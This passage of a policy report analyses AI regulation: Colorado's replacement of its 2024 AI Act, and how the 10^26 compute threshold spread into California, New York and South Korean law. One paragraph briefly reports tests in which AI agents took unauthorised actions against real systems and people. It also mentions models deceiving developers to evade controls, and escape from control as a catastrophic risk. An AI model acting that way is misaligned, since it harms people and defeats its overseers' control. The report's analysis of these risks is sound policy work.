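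For now, a job applicant has to rely mainly on the data protection law, which lets people request a review of decisions that software makes alone, including decisions about their professional profile. An employer can avoid such reviews by having a recruiter make the final choice from the software's ranked list. Brazil has banned discrimination in hiring since the 1990s, but an applicant would first have to discover that the software had ranked them lower because of their sex or race. No law in force specifically requires the employer to check for this.

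## Colorado's AI Act

The US state of Colorado passed an AI law in May 2024 and replaced it two years later, before enforcing any of it. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, a week after EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules on which Colorado had modelled its own. Polis had wanted the law rewritten since the day he signed it, so the replacement may not have been a response to the EU's delay.

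### What Colorado took from the EU

Senate Bill 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, loan, home, education or medical care. Priebe and Riley (2026) write in *Colorado's AI Reset* that the state "imported the conceptual architecture of the EU AI Act". Like the EU, Colorado divided duties between developers and deployers and required risk management and impact assessments. But it gave both tasks to deployers, while the EU puts most of the work on developers.

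The Act's central duty was an American one, requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or results that disfavour people because of race, sex, age or similar characteristics. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* explains that a deployer could show reasonable care by running a programme consistent with the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Colorado therefore did not need the European technical standards whose delay led the EU to postpone its rules.

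Colorado planned to act before the EU. Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024, four days before EU governments gave their own AI Act final approval. Colorado's duties were due to start in February 2026, six months before the EU's.

### Two years of attempts to change it

When Polis signed the act, he objected that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, and asked legislators to amend it. Amendments failed in the 2025 regular session. Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again, but legislators only delayed the act's start to 30 June 2026. His working group consulted for about six months and published a draft replacement on 17 March 2026.

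By then the federal government was also opposing the act. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order cited Colorado's act as an example, on the ground that the act would make AI systems "produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes for protected groups. The Justice Department set up a task force to bring the cases. Attempts to override state AI laws through Congress had failed. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, Polis had supported a ten-year moratorium on such laws, while Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed it.

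Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. In its complaint, xAI (2026) argued that the act was an attempt to embed Colorado's views in AI systems and violated the constitutional right to free speech. It also argued that an exemption for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" wrote discrimination into law. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, arguing that the act would require companies to adjust their systems by race or sex whenever the results showed a disparity.

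That objection has some merit, because the act covered unequal results as well as intentional discrimination. But American employment law has long allowed claims over unequal results, and the act required only reasonable care. No court has ruled on the argument. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes Weiser as already sceptical of the act. He agreed to a pause, and on 27 April a magistrate judge ordered him not to enforce the act for the time being.

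Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Both majorities were large, and Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had championed the 2024 act, also sponsored the replacement. The federal campaign continued after the repeal, and Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal still singled out the 2024 act.

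### What the new law dropped and kept

The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, predictions or similar output for decisions about people. The law applies when that output "materially influences" a consequential decision.

| Subject | Act of 2024 | Law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No AI-specific duty, but existing anti-discrimination law applies |
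| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Required of deployers | None |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination found | Required | None |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Required | Required, with less detail |
| Notice to the people affected | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
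| Correcting wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |
| Businesses with fewer than 50 employees | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |

The new law removes the duties that required companies to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone. Most of the remaining provisions give people rights they can use after a decision, and the 2024 act already had versions of those rights.

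The new law is broader in some respects. Goodwin points out that it covers banks and credit unions that the 2024 act exempted, and that it applies to software that is more than a trivial factor in a decision, while the 2024 act applied only to software that was a substantial factor. However, the new law treats most insurers as compliant if they follow Colorado's separate insurance rules, and it largely exempts health care providers and health insurers except when they make employment decisions.

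If a decision breaks anti-discrimination law, the developer and the deployer share liability according to fault, and a contract cannot shift one company's share to the other. Goodwin expects this to push companies towards the testing that the law no longer requires, because they will want evidence that they took care. That is plausible for large employers with legal departments. For other companies, the incentive depends on how likely a claim is, and rejected applicants have little way of knowing how the software treated everyone else.

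### Software that ranks job applicants

The new law covers ranking software. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lists ranking among the ways software can influence a decision, and it applies to job applicants who live in Colorado and to people elsewhere who apply for jobs there.

Suppose a Denver company receives 400 applications, and its recruiter reads only the 20 that the software ranks highest. From 1 January 2027, the company must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such software, and a clear notice on the application page should be enough. Within 30 days of rejecting the other 380 applicants, it must send each of them a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. The company must also explain how they can exercise their rights and find out the software's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used.

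Any of the 380 can then ask the company to correct wrong facts, such as a missing qualification, but not the score itself. They can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the power to change the decision and who looks at the underlying evidence rather than simply accepting the ranking. If hundreds of people asked, the company could argue that reviewing every file was not "commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define.

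The developer must tell the company the software's intended and harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and provide instructions for human review. Both the developer and the company must keep records for at least three years. Neither has to test whether the software ranks older applicants lower, a test the EU will require of the developer from December 2027. Colorado does more than South Korea to inform applicants, because South Korea's notice may reach only the employer that buys the software.

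The law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. An employer could therefore avoid these duties by replacing the ranked list with AI summaries of each CV, although a summary that leaves out an applicant's best experience may hurt them as much as a low score.

Weiser's draft rules, published on 11 August, would make the explanations more specific. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, an employer would have to give the principal reasons for the outcome, and a general reference to "internal policies" would not be enough. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that Weiser also asked the public to choose between two tests for when a tool influences a decision.

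### Enforcement after 1 January 2027

The new law may be weakly enforced at first. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must normally give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in the financial year ending June 2027, assuming it would need two-fifths of a full-time post.

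The xAI case is a further obstacle to enforcement. The April order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session. xAI has 28 days to file its request once the state adopts its final rules, which are due by 1 January. The docket showed no request by 16 November. If xAI files one in January, the attorney general could probably never penalise violations from the law's first weeks or months.

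The order does not limit the pause to xAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes it as a pause for the whole law, though lawyers at Jenner & Block read it as protecting only xAI. EPIC thinks the rewrite may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot because it removed many of the provisions the company had challenged.

The order also matters for the 2024 act. SB 26-189 does not repeal that act until 1 January 2027, so the old duties formally took effect on 30 June 2026. Nobody has had to worry about enforcement of those duties, because the attorney general was also the only official who could enforce the 2024 act.

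Business groups still want more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties, or a grace period. Weiser's department kept the January date in its October draft but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". As Crenshaw notes, this promise does not bind later decisions, and Weiser's term ends in January 2027. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

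### Whether the EU's delay was a cause

The EU's political agreement of May 2026 came too late to prompt Colorado to set up the group that recommended the new law, although Goodwin lists it among the causes. The group published its draft seven weeks before the agreement, and legislators introduced the bill six days before it.

A weaker version of the claim is possible, because the working group could have known that the EU was hesitating. Reports that the European Commission was considering a pause had appeared by June 2025, and the Commission proposed the delay that November. But Polis had asked for changes in May 2024, and the first amendments had failed before those reports appeared.

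The content of Colorado's new law does not suggest European influence either. The EU delayed its high-risk duties but kept them largely intact, whereas Colorado deleted the corresponding duties. The new law is closer to California's privacy rules, which also use the term "automated decision-making technology" and set requirements for it that start on the same date, 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) calls the California rules the closest state equivalent, although California lets people opt out of some automated decisions and Colorado does not.

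The signed text cites many American statutes on credit, health and education records but never mentions the EU. A legislator may still have raised the EU's delay in debate, since statutes rarely include legislators' motives. But the bill's supporters had little need to raise it because they had stronger domestic arguments.

Priebe and Riley conclude that business pressure and the governor's working group produced most of the changes, and that federal hostility and the lawsuit sped up the last two weeks. They also note that the new law removes the provisions Trump's order criticised most directly. Companies had complained about the act's burdens well before the order, however, so this overlap is limited evidence of the order's influence. Still, a rewrite that failed twice in 2025 passed easily in 2026. The main differences were the working group's draft, the executive order and the lawsuit,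 with the 30 June deadline approaching. American officials were also pressing the EU to simplify its digital rules, so federal pressure may have contributed to both Colorado's retreat and the EU's.

The EU's hesitation could have slightly helped opponents of Colorado's act. If the EU's rules had started in August 2026, companies selling in both places would have had to do much of the same work anyway, which would have weakened their case against the act. Colorado employers with no European business would have had no such overlap. The governor, the federal government and many of the state's businesses wanted the act changed whatever the EU did, and I think the legislature would have replaced it on much the same timetable if the EU had kept its original dates.

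## The 10^26 compute threshold after the United States revoked it

In October 2023, President Biden created a federal AI rule that covered only the developers of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California, New York and South Korea have since written the rule's training compute threshold, 10^26 operations, into their own laws.

### What the number counts

A developer trains an AI model by running text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, which the law firm Orrick (2024) describes as a mathematical operation on numbers with decimals. The threshold is a total of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), although some official documents wrongly add "per second". Models above the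 threshold are subject to extra duties, but they are not illegal or necessarily dangerous.

For a language model, engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Meta said in 2024 that its largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and had learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

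6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over a third of 10^26. An outsider who does not know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware instead. Meta used about 31 million hours of chip time, on chips that can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second. Assuming the chips ran at full speed gives 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which would wrongly put the model over the threshold. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and these ran at about 35% of full speed.

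### How the number spread

The White House's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to require reports to the Commerce Department. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people try to make the model do harm. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about 33 days at the fraction of full speed Meta achieved.

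The 10^26 threshold was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly. The department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it. The Trump administration revoked the order that set the threshold on its first day in office, according to the legal news site Mondaq (2026).

By then the number had reached California through SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for dangerous abilities. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), states that the bill used the same threshold as Biden's order. The bill's definition of a computing cluster is even stronger evidence of copying, because it repeats the order's figure of 10^20 operations a second and its condition that the machines share networking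 of over 100 gigabits per second. Two drafters might independently choose the same power of ten, but they would be unlikely to choose that combination.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, also had his own reason for the figure. The largest models of the time had used about 10^25 operations, and he argued that nobody could rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation without testing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

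SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, became law in September 2025, eight months after the revocation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) names SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and a report by the governor's expert group as the bill's inspirations, so the federal order influenced it indirectly. The wording still shows the connection, since the order, both Californian bills and New York's law all count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU counts only floating-point operations.

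The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined covered developers partly by their spending on compute, but legislators had already agreed to replace that test with one based on revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of California's definitions word for word, so the final act's immediate model was California.

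South Korea's parliament left the threshold to be set by decree. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published its draft in November 2025, it justified 10^26 by citing overseas trends and "the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". The United States had revoked its federal standard almost ten months earlier. The ministry may have meant California's law, which an annex to the announcement names. The annex also mentions the EU's figure of 10^25, so officials knowingly chose the higher of two foreign models.

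The three governments needed nothing else from Washington, so they could manage after the revocation, but they lost the regular updates that the Commerce Department was supposed to make.

### What the laws require

*California SB 53* (2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

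With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must provide the state with summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and it may not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. Developers with less revenue have fewer duties: they must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow similar whistleblower rules.

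| | EU | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | 10^26 or more, plus two other conditions |
| Main duty | Test the model and reduce serious risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | As in California, but the framework must go into detail | Assess and reduce risks, and report the results to the ministry |
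| Enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Science ministry |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026, with no fines until at least January 2027 |

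New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both require a warning within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's new office can also make rules and charge large developers for the cost of supervising them.

The EU presumes that models above its lower threshold, which the AI Omnibus left unchanged, pose "systemic risk". The Commission can also designate smaller models on other grounds, such as having 10,000 registered business users. Meta's Llama model, at 3.8 × 10^25, is above the EU's threshold but below the other three.

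### Whether the copies form a floor

The thresholds cover very few developers. Schwab and colleagues used California's figure to test which countries host a leading AI developer. Estimates from July 2026 put the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below it. No South Korean company had crossed it either, so the country's duties for the largest models currently apply only to foreign companies. Haggard and McKinney point out that the Korean rules reach every leading developer, because all of them have users there. Narrow coverage is not a serious defect in itself, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

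These laws could protect people elsewhere if the companies apply one safety framework worldwide, and they probably mostly do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published frameworks before any law required them, and tied their safeguards to what a model can do, not to where its users live. Schwab and her co-authors report the argument that adapting a model for each market would cost more than following the EU's code of practice everywhere. But that argument applies only to companies that signed the code. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

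The American laws make companies' safety frameworks binding but specify little of what they must contain. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards. A company can write a strict or lenient framework, and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The binding framework can also cover less than the company's other promises. For example, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its broader safety policy voluntary.

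*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. The resulting minimum requirements are close to what the leading companies were already doing, so they matter most if one of those companies wants to abandon its own practices or if a newcomer never had any.

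The California and New York laws leave large gaps in the duty to report incidents. A developer need not report the theft of a model's weights unless the theft leads to death or injury. In July 2026, according to Schwab and her co-authors, the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. A developer would probably not have to report a similar event under either law if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed far below $1 billion, unless the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls.

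Enforcement depends on a few officials. In California, the maximum fine for a company just above the revenue threshold is 0.2% of its annual revenue, though it could be fined more than once. Neither California's law nor New York's sets a fine for developers with less revenue, even though they have some of the same duties. California's emergency services office must start producing summaries of incident reports from 1 January 2027, and New York's new office must do so from 2028. Until then, outsiders have little evidence of whether companies report what they should.

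### Objections to the threshold

Newsom made the best-known case against relying on compute in his veto message. He warned that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups argued that such a threshold would also burden harmless large models.

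Both points are correct, but they are stronger objections to using compute to measure danger than to using it to decide whom to question first. Wiener replied that average performance rises predictably with training compute, even if performance on any one task does not. Before training starts, a developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it learns what the model can do only afterwards. The threshold still leaves out dangerous specialised models. Biden's order partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold for biological models, but California, New York and South Korea did not copy that provision.

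The industry groups also predicted in 2024 that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. The Assembly committee's analysis cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much compute as those of 2023, which would put them near 10^27. As hardware improves, more developers will cross the threshold, though the revenue test will exempt the smaller ones from the heaviest duties. Better training methods are a bigger problem, because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute. SB 53 counts compute used in later fine-tuning, which helps a little. But a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The original RAISE Act covered some distilled models, but the final version does not mention them.

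The governments differ in how easily they can update the threshold. South Korea can change it by decree, and the European Commission can amend its own. An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes.

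### Federal pre-emption and the order of June 2026

Congress could override the state laws by passing a federal law that pre-empts them. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, reports that the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws 99 to 1 in 2025, and that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to try again.

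A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, followed in June. It would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It would also create federal duties for developers of the most capable models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that these duties closely track the laws of California and New York and a similar Illinois bill. The federal government would therefore be adopting rules from states that had modeled theirs on its own revoked order. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of these models, but considers it harmful on balance because it would pre-empt so many state laws. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

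The federal government has returned to the subject with a voluntary scheme. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as the administration's first direct involvement in testing models before release.

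The order does not use a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. These tests measure one danger more directly than compute does, and could identify a small model that falls below the 10^26 threshold. But they do not cover biological weapons or loss of control, and outsiders cannot check them because they are classified. Developers can also decline to take part, so the scheme could not replace the state laws as a legal minimum if Congress pre-empted them. The South Korean and EU thresholds would remain, because Congress has no power over them.
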